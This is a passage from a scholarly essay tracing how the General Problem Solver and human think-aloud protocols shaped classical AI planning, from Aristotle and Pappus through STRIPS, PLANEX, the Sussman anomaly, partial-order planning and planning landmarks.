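The student and the program took up the same rules in nearly the same order and ran into the same obstacles. They also made the same mistake, since rule 8 was the right place to start. The 1959 paper shows GPS solving this problem by using rule 8 twice, keeping R ⊃ ~P as one line and ~R ⊃ Q as another. Rule 2 changes the second line to ~Q ⊃ R. Rule 12 combines two implications that share a letter, which eliminates R and gives ~Q ⊃ ~P. Rule 6 then gives Q ∨ ~P, and rule 5 gives the target.

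GPS found that solution with a second method, which the paper calls planning. It simplifies the problem by ignoring tildes, connectives and the order of letters, so the starting line becomes (PR)(QR) and the target becomes (PQ). It then solves the simpler problem and uses the solution as a guide to the original one. Its first plan failed, but its second worked. Newell, Shaw and Simon described planning as an antidote to means-ends analysis, which looks only one step ahead and so detects only that rule 8 removes a letter.

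The program and a person making the same mistake is better evidence that they share a method than both succeeding, because every correct solution ends at the target, while there are many ways to go wrong. Still, the loss of a letter is easy to see on the blackboard, and a solver using a different method might also have been deterred by it.

### Where the program and the student parted

Newell and Simon counted five exceptions to the match, some more serious than others. Twice, the student did in one step what took GPS two. He dismissed both versions of rule 8 in a single remark, and he asked for rule 6 on both halves of the line together, whereas GPS dealt with the left half first and the horseshoe on the right later. Newell and Simon suggested that he might have considered the two versions of rule 8 silently and reported both results at once, but they admitted that they would have liked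 the program to do the same.

Newell and Simon called the student's change of mind about rule 6 a strong departure from the trace. GPS and the student both arrived at (~R ∨ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q), but GPS made a new move to get there, while the student took back an old one. Nothing in the program corresponded to his reversal. Newell and Simon thought it implied a mechanism that GPS lacked, perhaps several, and suggested adding "a little continuous hindsight about its past actions".

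The program's trace also does not distinguish imagined lines from written ones, whereas the student rejected rule 8 in his head but had the experimenter write down the results of rule 6. The trace contains a good deal of explicit searching that the student never mentioned. Newell and Simon assumed that much had happened without his commenting on it or even being aware of it. That fits what Ericsson and Simon later said about gaps in transcripts, but it also means that nothing in the transcript can confirm or contradict many of the program's steps.

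Newell and Simon cautioned that one short protocol leaves many degrees of freedom. Someone fitting a program to a few minutes of talk can adjust the ranking of differences, the contents of the table and the order in which GPS tries the rules. If the table had put rule 7 ahead of rule 8, the program would have started in a different place from the student. A good fit to one transcript is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the same settings also predict what the student does next or what he does on another problem.

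In a paper for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) argued more harshly that the exceptions pointed to a different kind of thinking. On this reading, the student handled both versions of rule 8 together because he saw that the two halves of the line played the same part. He took back rule 6 because he understood its purpose, and so could see that using it again would only undo the first use. Dreyfus likened the mismatch over rule 6 to the planetary discrepancies that led astronomers to give up Ptolemy's system, and the proposed "hindsight" to one more epicycle.

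Dreyfus doubted that more search would help because the student went straight to the faulty step, while a program that rechecked every past step at every stage would soon bog down. But GPS already stored, with each goal, the larger goal it served and the attempts made on it, so programming it to check only the relevant steps seems possible, though Newell and Simon hadn't done so.

Dreyfus also objected to the idea of a theory with five exceptions, comparing it to a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. That standard seems too strict for a program fitted to one person, and Dreyfus himself allowed that a working hypothesis needn't explain everything. But Newell and Simon went further, concluding that the free behaviour of a reasonably intelligent person can be understood as the product of a complex but finite set of laws. An imperfect match to a few minutes of one student's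 talk can't support so broad a claim.

Dreyfus's most useful criticism concerns planning. Before GPS could simplify a logic problem, someone had to decide which features to ignore, and the programmers had already divided the twelve rules into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus thought that seeing what is essential in a problem was the intelligent part of the work, and that people had done it before the program ran. His forecast that digital computers could not go much further without such abilities of their own has held up poorly, but he was right about GPS. The same criticism applies to the ranking of differences, which the programmers also supplied.

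### One program with two purposes

Newell and Simon noted that people often insist on distinguishing carefully between getting a machine to perform a task and getting it to perform the task as a human would. They wrote that GPS "maximally confuses" the two, and they thought both projects benefited. The trouble over rule 6 is a good example of how psychology benefited, because the missing mechanism became obvious only when the trace lacked it.

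*In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) quotes Newell's autobiography, which describes the quest to understand the mind as the central line of his research. Simon recalled that after the first programs, Newell focused increasingly on the inflexibilities that kept GPS and the others from becoming a general theory of the mind.

This confusion makes it hard to trace the human content of AI's planning concepts. A feature of GPS might be there because the student did it, because it made the program work, or because it suited the computer. The permanent storage of goals seems to have been chosen to suit the computer, and the three measures of difficulty seem to have been added to make the program work. The transcript shows the student trying to remove whatever blocked a promising rule, but almost any programmer would have come up with the same method after deciding that the solver should use goals and operators.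 A feature's origin can't be determined from the code, and the papers seldom try to establish it.

Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a program, taken as a theory, describes one organism in a particular class of situations. If GPS failed to match a second student, they could therefore answer that the second student needed a different variant of it. That answer is reasonable, since people differ, but it makes the general theory hard to refute.

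### Eleven kinds of task

A separate question was how general GPS was, that is, how many subjects it could handle. The 1959 paper works through one example outside logic, a proof that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1, for which GPS needed 33 goals. GPS roughly followed the schoolroom advice to turn everything into sines and cosines, though clumsily and without having been given that advice. Newell, Shaw and Simon even hoped that GPS might manage everyday common sense, such as working out how to get a son to nursery school when the car battery is dead.

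Progress was slower than that suggests. Four years later, the version in Newell's manual had complete information for only two tasks, the logic problems and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In the puzzle, a small boat must carry both groups across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

George Ernst took up the question of generality in a thesis at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which he and Newell revised as *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). They gave a new version of the program eleven kinds of task. Besides missionaries and cannibals, these included:

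- moving the disks in the Tower of Hanoi
- getting a monkey to some bananas
- measuring out water with two jugs
- finding simple integrals
- proving a theorem in predicate logic
- parsing a sentence
- continuing a series of letters

The Tower of Hanoi shows the method at its best. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. If the position of the largest disk is ranked as the most difficult difference, GPS tries to move that disk first, but smaller disks are in the way. Moving them becomes a subgoal, which is easier than its parent because the disks are smaller. The same is true at every level down, so the rule that a subgoal must be easier than its parent never blocks a subgoal that GPS needs.

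GPS could not solve the Königsberg bridge problem, in which the task is to walk through the city and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Leonhard Euler proved that no such walk exists by considering instead how many bridges meet at each piece of land. GPS could only work on the question in the form it was given. It could try one route after another, but it had no means of showing that every route must fail.

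GPS's successes were also modest. The examples were small, and programs written only for integration could already do much harder integrals. Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, traced much of the difficulty to the way GPS represented its tasks. A representation has to be rich enough to express many different problems, but simple enough for the program's fixed methods to find differences in it and select operators. Making a representation richer tends to make it harder for those methods to use.

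For every new task, the researchers themselves had to decide what the states and operators were and which differences mattered most, and good choices could make a problem easy. On the Tower of Hanoi, ranking the disks by size largely solves the problem. When GPS moved from logic to jugs and disks, it kept the same procedure of comparing, choosing an operator and setting a subgoal, along with the same limits on the tree. Very little in that procedure is specific to the student at the blackboard. The details that made the program resemble him, such as giving a lost letter more weight than a surplus one, were part of the information about logic, so GPS did not use them on other subjects.

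## Ideas of means and ends that came before the experiments

Means-ends analysis combines setting subgoals with choosing each action for the difference it reduces. Either can occur without the other. Hill climbing reduces a difference without setting subgoals. Someone who has to be at the airport by noon, and works back to when the taxi must come, has subgoals but needn't measure how far the present situation is from the goal. Premise 1 of the inheritance argument, that researchers took AI's planning concepts from records of human problem solving, could therefore be true of one idea and false of the other.

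### Working back from the end

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor, for example, takes healing as the end and asks what would produce it, then what would produce that, until he comes to something he can do himself. He then acts in the reverse order, starting with the step he thought of last. The parent with the dead car battery also reasons backward, from nursery school to the telephone. If several means would work, Aristotle's deliberator looks for the easiest and best. If he comes to an impossibility, such as needing money that he can't get, he gives up.

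This is mainly a description of how people think, but it is partly a standard of good thinking, because Aristotle restricts it to what a sensible person would deliberate about and leaves out fools and madmen. He also excludes children and animals because, in his view, they act voluntarily but don't choose, and deliberation leads to choice. One of the oldest accounts of subgoals was therefore about human thinking, although a chain of causes would be the same for any creature able to follow it back. Aristotle's deliberator asks only what would bring the goal about and never compares the present situation with the goal.

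Aristotle compared the search for means to an end with the analysis of a geometrical construction. Centuries later, Pappus of Alexandria described the geometers' method in a passage translated in MacTutor's *Pappus on analysis and synthesis in geometry*. He called analysis "solution backwards". The geometer supposes that the thing sought is already done, asks what it would result from, and repeats the question until he reaches something familiar. Synthesis then reverses these steps to produce the construction.

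Suppose the task is to draw an equilateral triangle on a given line. If the triangle were already there, its third corner would be as far from each end of the line as the ends are from each other. It would therefore lie on two circles, one centered on each end, with the line as their radius. A compass can draw both, so the construction begins with them. Working backwards from the finished triangle gives the solver a direction, but the solver still has to think of the circles, which the problem doesn't mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Conceptions of Analysis* treats finding such extra lines as the most important feature of Greek analysis, and one that may take inspiration.

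Pappus was advising people who had finished the elements of geometry and wanted to be able to solve problems. His advice works because if B follows from A, then establishing A establishes B, whoever does it. But a geometer who draws consequences from the thing sought and arrives at something true hasn't yet proved the thing sought, because a false statement can have true consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether Pappus's wording overlooks this. A computer that reasoned in the same direction would also need to check that the thing sought follows from the true result.

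In 1945 George Polya revived the method in *How to Solve It*. The table of contents, which Cut the Knot reproduces, has entries for "Pappus" and "Working backwards". One of Polya's puzzles is to bring exactly six quarts of water from a river with a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail. Pouring three quarts out of the full large pail would leave six. The solver could measure those three if the small pail already held one quart, since it would have room for exactly three more. One quart remains in the large pail after the solver fills it and pours out four quarts twice. Getting one quart into the small pail is a subgoal, but a solver who cared only about getting closer to six quarts would have little reason to try it.

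Polya also gave advice, though he thought it should come from watching people. In a passage quoted in MacQuarrie's summary of *How to Solve It* (1992), he told readers "to observe and to imitate what other people do when solving problems", but he didn't supply transcripts for them to study.

Newell took every class that Polya taught at Stanford, so he had a better chance than most to absorb this. Yet *In Pursuit of Mind* notes that the early work on the Logic Theorist and GPS contains no reference to Polya. In a 1983 analysis of Polya's influence on problem solving in AI, Newell reflected on the absence of any explicit influence on himself, but suspected an implicit one. Simon was more definite about heuristic in general, and thought that a shared fascination with it helped him and Newell find common ground so quickly when they met in 1952. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind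 as computer*, trace the idea of heuristic search on Newell's side to Polya. These judgements were all made decades later. Working backwards is a natural enough idea that the Greeks had it, so without a citation it is hard to tell whether Newell took it from Polya or arrived at it independently.

### Thinking aloud in the 1930s

Simon wrote that "it occurred to the team" to have people think aloud while solving problems. The German psychologist Karl Duncker had done this two decades earlier, in a study published in 1935 and translated into English in 1945. Jäkel and Schreiber (2013), in *Introspection in Problem Solving*, point out that Duncker endorsed thinking aloud while keeping his distance from introspection, much as Newell and Simon later would. Duncker also recognized that protocols leave things out, writing that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

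In Duncker's best-known problem, a patient has a tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. People seldom went straight to an answer. They might first decide that the rays had to avoid the healthy tissue, then ask whether there was an open path to the tumour, and then think of the oesophagus. Or they might decide that the rays should be weak on the way in and strong at the tumour, and then think of sending several weak rays from different directions so that they crossed there. Each proposal answered one question and raised a narrower one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein summarize Duncker's finding as a series of reformulations of the problem that ends in an "aha".

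Duncker's account describes human thinking from records and includes subgoals. It also comes close to difference reduction, because the solvers notice what is wrong with a proposal and look for a way to fix it. *Problem Solving*, a chapter of a Macmillan psychology textbook, presents Duncker's studies under the heading "Means–Ends Analysis", and the American edition describes the patient's condition as a current state and the cure as a goal state. These terms belong to Newell and Simon's tradition, and the textbook applies them retrospectively to work from the 1930s. Duncker had no rule linking kinds of difference to kinds of action, as the table in GPS does.

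How much Newell and Simon owed to Duncker is unclear. In a letter that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, Simon defended the 1958 paper's emphasis on continuity with earlier psychology and said it came from "a careful assessment of the work of Selz and Duncker". But the paper's ten references include neither Duncker nor Polya. The paper does credit Otto Selz, another German psychologist, through the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had used Selz's theory to analyse how chess players think.

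Newell and colleagues compared Selz's theory with their program almost point by point. Selz described a problem as a gap to be filled by something that stands in a specified relation to what is given. In his theory, the solver finds means and applies them, trying another method if one fails. Newell and colleagues also found the Logic Theorist's hierarchy of problems and subproblems "quite comparable" to what de Groot had reported in chess players. If they had learned about subgoals from de Groot, premise 1 would be true of subgoals by way of older records. But they made the comparison after building the program and offered it as evidence that the program resembled people, so it doesn't show where they got the idea.

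### Organizations, chess and final causes

Simon had written about chains of means and ends himself in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a study of decision-making in organizations, so he did not need de Groot for the idea. For example, someone mailing a letter contracts his leg muscles to take a step, takes steps to reach the mailbox, and goes to the mailbox to send somebody information. Simon arranged such goals in a hierarchy, where each goal is an end for the levels below it and a means for the levels above.

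He meant this to describe people and organizations, but he also used it as a standard for rational behaviour. He warned that real hierarchies are seldom complete, because the ultimate aims are often vague or in conflict. One of AI's founders came to hierarchies of goals largely by studying organizations, which lends a little support to Melanie Mitchell's suspicion that the corporation is the real model for a single-minded AI. But the scheme fits the person on the way to the mailbox just as well as it fits a firm.

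The 1958 paper doesn't cite this book either. But in the letters to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon said it was no accident that the first people to use computers in this way were already describing how decision makers in organizations handle information.

Newell was one of those people until the autumn of 1954, when he heard a talk by Oliver Selfridge about a program that learned to recognize patterns. The talk persuaded him to study the mind instead of organizations. Within months he had designed a chess program. According to Simon, the program would have had goals, generated subgoals to carry them out, and stopped searching when it found a move that was good enough. Newell never got it running, because the computers of the time had too little memory. He presented the design as an attempt to find out whether "an organized collection of rules of thumb" could learn to play good chess.

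The design prescribes what a machine should do. According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, Newell borrowed heavily from psychology for it and based it on the way he saw people try to play chess. This human source is much looser than a transcript. A design for an AI program included subgoals in 1955, about two years before the team began recording people solving logic problems.

When Newell presented the design that March, the commentator was Walter Pitts, a logician who had helped to found the mathematical study of neural networks. Pitts said that the other speakers were imitating the nervous system, whereas Newell preferred "to imitate the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind". He expected the two approaches to "come to the same thing in the end". "Final cause" is Aristotle's term for what a thing is for, as health is what medicine is for. The word "traditionally" matters for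 premise 1 because it suggests that Newell had taken subgoals from a long-standing way of talking about minds and hadn't discovered them in anybody's behaviour. The comment is less helpful on premise 2, that what researchers took describes human thinking in particular, because a traditional picture of the mind could be a picture of the human mind or of anything that acts for a purpose.

By then machines with purposes were no longer a strange idea. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, regarded the question as settled by a 1943 paper in which Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that feedback could give a machine a purpose. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and acts to reduce the difference. Colleagues at RAND had built small robots that rolled about looking for a power outlet when their batteries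 ran low. So difference reduction existed before 1957 in machines that nobody had modelled on a person solving a problem. But a thermostat deals with one kind of difference and has one response to it. It doesn't have to select a useful rule from twelve, and it doesn't make repairing a broken heater a subgoal.

### The Logic Theorist and what the protocols added

The Logic Theorist, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had developed by 1956, works backward from the theorem it has to prove. To prove "p implies p", it first looks for an axiom or proved theorem that becomes "p implies p" by substitution, and finds none. It then looks for one of the form "A implies (p implies p)", so that it would only have to prove A. In the one it finds, A is "p", which can't be proved because it isn't true in general. Finally, it tries to build a chain of implications. It already has the theorem "p implies (p or p)",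 so it only needs "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom.

The Logic Theorist treats each new thing to prove as a subgoal and can apply all its methods to it again. This is justified by a fact about proofs that Pappus's geometers also relied on. Newell and colleagues built the program in the "firm belief" that it would be practicable only if it used many human processes, but its subgoals are legitimate whether or not that belief was right.

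The Logic Theorist goes through its methods in a fixed order (substitution, detachment, forward chaining, backward chaining), regardless of how the expressions it compares differ. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's description of the program, as comparing the present state with the goal and choosing steps that reduce the difference, fits GPS much better. The Logic Theorist does make comparisons. Before it tries a theorem, it checks whether the theorem resembles the expression to be proved by counting features such as the number of different variables, and this rules out about nine theorems in ten. It also reduces differences on a small scale through a matching process that tries to make two expressions identical, for instance by rewriting an "or" as an "implies".

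The paper that describes these ideas came out in 1958, but the journal received it on 10 July 1957. It may well have been written before that summer's discovery of means-ends analysis, which would explain why it reads as if no detailed data existed. If so, it is a fairly good record of the ideas developed without the protocols: subgoals, working backwards, and tests of whether two expressions are alike.

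Before the protocols, Newell and Simon had no way to use a failure to choose what to try next. When the Logic Theorist can't make a theorem fit, it tries another theorem or another method. The engineering student at the blackboard, like GPS, used the obstacle to choose which rule to look for next. Newell and Simon might have reached this idea without a transcript, since feedback, Duncker's solvers and their own matching process all suggested it. But by Simon's account they got it from one, so premise 1 holds for choosing actions by the differences they reduce. It has very little support for subgoals, because Newell and Simon were already using them before they had any protocols.

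## From the General Problem Solver to classical planning

Premise 2 of the inheritance argument is that the ideas AI researchers took from people describe human thinking in particular. Whether that is true of AI planning depends partly on how much of GPS's detail about human thinking carried over into later planning programs. The most influential of these was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote around 1970 for a robot called Shakey. Shakey was a cart with a television camera, and it rolled through a few rooms and pushed large boxes.

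In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled that Fikes came to the institute from Carnegie Mellon in 1969, steeped in the GPS tradition, and that they used GPS as their "paradigmatic problem solving architecture". Nilsson and his colleagues had been working on logic and theorem-proving programs. The family tree of planning systems in *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990) includes both lines of work. It places studies of human problem solving among the outside influences on the field, and shows STRIPS building directly on GPS, a theorem prover and earlier work on search.

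In GPS, "planning" meant simplifying a problem and using the solution to the simpler version as a guide to solving the original. Early AI researchers also used the word when people did this. In the foreword to Allen, Hendler and Tate's *Readings in Planning*, Nilsson wrote that around 1970 he and his colleagues began using "plan" in its more usual sense of a detailed programme of action, for which he cited a Webster's dictionary in a footnote.

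### The frame problem

Cordell Green, also at the institute, had already written a program that planned for the robot by logic alone. It treated a planning problem as a theorem to prove, such as "there is a state in which box B is at place b". Any proof it found contained the actions that led to that state.

The difficulty was accounting for everything an action doesn't change. When the robot crosses a room, people take for granted that the boxes stay where they are, but a theorem prover can't conclude this without a statement from which it follows. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, gave an example of the statements Green's system needed: if an object is at x, then it is still at x after the robot goes from y to z. The system needed one for each relation that each action left unchanged, so ten actions and twenty kinds of fact could require nearly two hundred statements. The program also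 had to use them. If a box's position mattered at the tenth step of a plan, the program might first need nine small proofs that the box hadn't moved. AI researchers call this the *frame problem*.

Fikes and Nilsson avoided the frame problem, the need to specify everything an action leaves unchanged, by taking the effects of actions out of the logic. In STRIPS, each operator has a precondition, a *delete list* of facts that stop being true when the robot acts, and an *add list* of facts that become true. To work out the next state, the program removes the facts on the delete list, inserts those on the add list and keeps everything else. The rule that an action changes only what its lists mention became known as the STRIPS assumption.

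In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson described this format as "ad hoc", the result of frustration with the logic and a wish for a planner that worked. They also called their solution to the frame problem vague and flawed, and noted that many years passed before anyone made it precise. They still considered the format arguably their key technical contribution. It has no obvious debt to think-aloud protocols. In 1970, Nilsson and Fikes justified the convention on the grounds that it could drastically reduce the program's search. People may do something similar, since a parent planning the trip to nursery school doesn't check that the school will still be there after the phone call.

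### Fetching a box

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, worked through a short example. The robot is in room 1 and a box is in room 2. A door connects these two rooms, and another connects room 2 to room 3. The goal is to have a box in room 1, and there are two operators:

| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door | The robot is in a room with that door | The robot's old location | The robot is in the next room |
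| Push an object through a door | The robot and the object are in the same room, which has that door | The old locations of both | Both are in the next room |

STRIPS proceeds as follows:

1. It tries to prove from the facts that a box is in room 1. The proof fails, but the program can see that it could continue if it had the fact "the box is in room 1".
2. It looks through the add lists for an operator that would supply this fact, and finds pushing. The precondition of pushing the box into room 1 becomes a subgoal.
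3. It tries to prove the subgoal. The box is in room 2, which has a door to room 1, but the proof also needs "the robot is in room 2". Going through the door would add that, so its precondition becomes the next subgoal.
4. The robot is already in room 1, so the program can prove this subgoal. It applies the operator, which changes the robot's location to room 2.
5. It returns to the subgoal of pushing and can now prove it. It applies that operator too, and the robot and the box are both in room 1.
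6. It tries the original proof again, succeeds, and outputs the two-step plan.

*STRIPS* uses means-ends analysis, treating the unfinished proof as the difference between the present state and the goal. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) stated that they had adopted this strategy from GPS. Logic allowed them to describe much richer situations than GPS could handle. In one example, the program is given only the fact that a door leads from room 1 to room 2, and it uses a general rule about doors to infer that the robot can push a box from room 2 to room 1.

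STRIPS doesn't need GPS's table linking kinds of difference to operators, because the add lists already contain that information. It also lacks GPS's ranking of differences by difficulty, which was one of the features that made GPS go wrong in the same places as the engineering student. Fikes and Nilsson described no rule like the one in GPS that rejects a subgoal harder than its parent. They used a scoring formula to choose which branch of the search to work on next, based on factors such as how many goals remained and how complex the unfinished proof was.

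STRIPS also made mistakes. Fikes and Nilsson gave it a version of the monkey-and-bananas puzzle in which the robot must turn on a light switch too high to reach. (The real robot could neither climb nor work switches.) The plan had the robot go to a box, climb onto it, climb off again, push it to the switch, climb back on and turn on the light. Turning on the light requires the robot to be on a box and the box to be next to the switch. The program evidently dealt with these requirements in that order, so it had to undo the first to achieve the second.

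### A world that waits for the planner

The STRIPS assumption concerns what an action does. Classical planning separately assumes that the world is static, so only the planner can change it. In STRIPS, actions happen one at a time and take no time, and nobody else can move a box.

The engineering student at the blackboard worked in a static world, unlike the one people live in. The lines on the board changed only when he asked for a rule, and each rule did exactly what it was supposed to do. Fikes and Nilsson noted that most earlier AI research on problem solving had dealt with domains of this kind, such as chess, puzzles and theorem proving. If classical planning inherited its static world from the early experiments, that feature came from the task rather than from the person doing it.

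The assumption failed constantly with a real robot, because wheels slip and cameras give inaccurate distances. So Fikes and his colleagues wrote a second program, PLANEX, to supervise each plan as the robot carried it out. PLANEX used *kernels*. The kernel at each point in a plan is the set of facts that must be true there for the rest of the plan to work. PLANEX couldn't just compare the world with the planner's prediction, because the two would hardly ever match exactly and most mismatches wouldn't matter.

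In the box-fetching example, the first kernel includes the facts that the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and a door connects the rooms. The second is the same except that the robot is in room 2. The last is that the box is in room 1. After every action, PLANEX checks the last kernel first and works backwards until it finds one that is true:

- If somebody has already put the box in room 1, the last kernel is true and the robot stops.
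- If the robot has failed to get through the door, the first kernel is still true and the robot tries again.
- If somebody has moved the box to room 3, no kernel is true, because room 3 has no door to room 1. STRIPS has to make a new plan.

Fikes and colleagues noticed that PLANEX sometimes corrected mistakes in STRIPS's plans. In the light-switch plan, for instance, PLANEX should have skipped climbing on and off the box, because everything the robot needed for the push was true once it reached the box. Hendler and colleagues describe a film in which Charley Rosen, the founder of the institute's AI laboratory, wears a sinister cloak and moves the boxes while Shakey is carrying out a plan. PLANEX recovered by using information that STRIPS had kept.

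A kernel shows which facts the robot depends on. PLANEX only checked which facts were true and then continued, repeated a step or requested a new plan. It did nothing to keep those facts true.

### The Sussman anomaly

Gerald Sussman discussed a simpler version of the light-switch problem in his 1973 doctoral dissertation. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, and the planner can move only one block at a time.

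A planner that deals with the two parts of the goal separately gets stuck. As Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) explains, a planner that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it can't get at B without taking A off again. If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on top of C while C is still on A, and has to undo that to free A. Starting the first way and repairing the damage takes five moves:

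1. C to the table
2. A onto B
3. A to the table
4. B onto C
5. A onto B

Only three moves are needed: C to the table, B onto C, and then A onto B. According to teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, STRIPS produced inefficient plans in such cases.

The three-move solution requires the planner to free A, leave that part of the goal unfinished, move B, and then come back to A. Earl Sacerdoti's program NOAH (1975) could do this because it didn't fix the order of its actions too early. It was the first *partial-order planner*, a program that builds up a set of actions and orders any two of them only when there is a reason to. In Sacerdoti's example, someone has to paint a ceiling and a ladder. If the ladder is painted first, it will be wet when the painter needs to climb it. NOAH planned the two tasks separately, checked for such conflicts, and then put the ceiling first.

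Later partial-order planners recorded the reasons for their actions as *causal links*, each connecting an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs it. The fact must stay true between the two actions, according to Linköping University's slides *The Partial Order Causal Link Search Space* (2019). An action that could delete the fact between them is a *threat*, and the planner usually removes it by placing that action before or after the linked pair.

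Dyer's teaching notes, *Solving the Sussman Anomaly using the POP Algorithm*, apply this method to the three blocks. In simplified form, the planner begins with the two actions the goal calls for, "put A on B" and "put B on C", in no particular order. Putting B on C requires that nothing is on B. "Put A on B" threatens that condition, so the planner schedules it after "put B on C". Putting A on B requires that nothing is on A, so the planner adds "put C on the table". Moving C requires that nothing is on C. "Put B on C" threatens that condition, so the planner schedules it after "put C on the table". The order is now complete, and the plan has three moves.

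Resolving every threat as soon as it appears can waste effort. Smith and Peot (1993), in *Postponing Threats in Partial-Order Planning*, showed that a planner can safely ignore many threats until the plan is otherwise finished, because some order of the actions is then guaranteed to remove them.

These planners protect facts in a stronger sense than PLANEX did, but only against other actions in the same plan, and only while a later step needs the fact. The second limit matters for the later discussion of whether self-preservation could be a protected condition.

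Partial-order planning also separates the two ideas that Newell and Simon had combined in means-ends analysis, setting subgoals and choosing actions by the differences they reduce. It still sets subgoals, since the planner must deal with every unmet precondition. But McDermott (1996), in *A Heuristic Estimator for Means-Ends Analysis in Planning*, pointed out that a partial-order planner has no current situation. It has a collection of actions that it may not yet have ordered, so it can't compare the present state with the goal as GPS did. A leading approach to planning therefore no longer chose actions by the differences they reduce, which is the part of means-ends analysis that best fits Simon's story of the 1957 protocol.

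### Graphs and estimates

Means-ends analysis came back in another form in the 1990s. McDermott presented a planner called Unpop in a paper whose opening section is called "Reinventing GPS". In each state, Unpop works backwards from the goal until it reaches actions it could take immediately. It estimates how many actions lie between the present state and the goal, and extends the plan with one of the actions it could take now. Then it discards the whole structure of subgoals and builds a new one for the next state.

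McDermott's main test was a grid of street corners, some of them locked, with keys of different shapes placed around it. A robot could carry only one key at a time, and the shortest solution took 43 steps. A blind search would face more than 16 million situations. Unpop examined about 60 partial plans in half an hour and found a solution within five steps of the shortest. McDermott remarked that people find the problem quite simple, partly because they treat a long run of moves as a single step, which Unpop could not do.

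Unpop did badly on a problem about servicing a refrigerator. The robot has to remove four screws to get inside, but all four must be back in place at the end. Unpop counted the screws as part of the goal it had already achieved, so it tried to avoid disturbing them. It considered every way of removing two or three screws before it considered removing all four.

Meanwhile Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst had written Graphplan (1995), which works forwards. It builds a graph of the facts that might be true after one step, two steps and so on until the goal appears, then searches the graph for a plan. McDermott described it as "blindingly fast" on some kinds of problem.

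From the late 1990s, many of the strongest planners searched forwards through states and, like Unpop, automatically estimated the distance to the goal. A common way to get the estimate is to ignore the actions' delete lists. Once a fact becomes true in this simplified problem, it stays true, so the planner can quickly find a solution and count its steps. Fetching the box takes two steps in both the simplified problem and the real one. For the refrigerator, the estimate is too low because a screw that the robot has removed still counts as being in place.

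Ignoring delete lists resembles planning in the old GPS sense, but Dreyfus's objection that people had already picked out the essential features is weaker here. The simplification is the same for every problem, so nobody has to judge what matters in a new one, though somebody still has to write down the actions.

Planners still use the basic STRIPS format. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a robot planner that uses heuristic search, with states and actions written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems that grew out of STRIPS. Researchers have also started using large language models to generate the heuristics. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines such heuristics with proofs that they never overestimate the distance to the goal, which allows a planner to guarantee an optimal plan. Language models can also do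 the planning themselves, as *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) concludes. Since these models learned from human writing, they could bring human habits back into planning independently of GPS.

### A problem with no solver in it

The clearest evidence on premise 2 comes from the definition of a planning problem that researchers settled on. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, give a standard version. A state *s* is a set of facts. An action *a* consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), its add list add(*a*) and its delete list del(*a*). If every fact in pre(*a*) is in *s*, the result of taking the action is

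Result(*s*, *a*) = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*)

which means the facts in *s* together with those on the add list, minus those on the delete list. If a precondition is missing, the result is undefined. (STRIPS deleted before it added, but the order matters only if a fact is on both lists.) The result of a sequence of actions comes from applying them one after another.

A planning problem is a triple (*A*, *I*, *G*), where *A* is a set of actions, *I* is the set of facts true at the start, and *G* is the set of goal facts. A plan is any sequence of actions from *A* that leads from *I* to a state containing every fact in *G*.

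This definition does not refer to a solver, and it includes no differences, heuristics, memory or subgoals. A program that found plans by trying every sequence of actions in alphabetical order would therefore be solving the same problem as a person. The definition still derives partly from the study of human problem solving, because it descends from STRIPS, which drew on GPS.

Some subgoals reflect the structure of the problem and not only the choices of the solver. Hoffmann and colleagues define a *landmark* as a fact that is true at some point in every plan that solves the problem, either in the starting state or after at least one of the actions. Facts in the starting state and the goal are trivially landmarks, and the interesting ones are those that must become true in between.

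In the box-fetching problem, "the robot is in room 2" is a landmark. The box can enter room 1 only if the robot pushes it through a door from room 2, the only room with a door to room 1. To push the box, the robot must be in the same room, so in every plan the robot is in room 2 at some point. In some plans the robot also enters room 3, but in others it doesn't, so "the robot is in room 3" isn't a landmark.

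This argument depends only on the rooms, the doors and the two operators, so it holds for means-ends analysis, Graphplan and a person with a map. Removing the landmark requires changing the problem. For example, if the robot could also pull a box in from the next room with a rope, it would no longer have to go to room 2.

The order in which a solver should achieve goals can also depend on the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues say that two goals have a *reasonable order* if a solver that achieves the second one first must undo it to achieve the other. In the Sussman anomaly, this puts "B on C" before "A on B". The ordering applies to any solver that moves one block at a time, but whether a solver makes the mistake of stacking A on B too early depends on how it plans.

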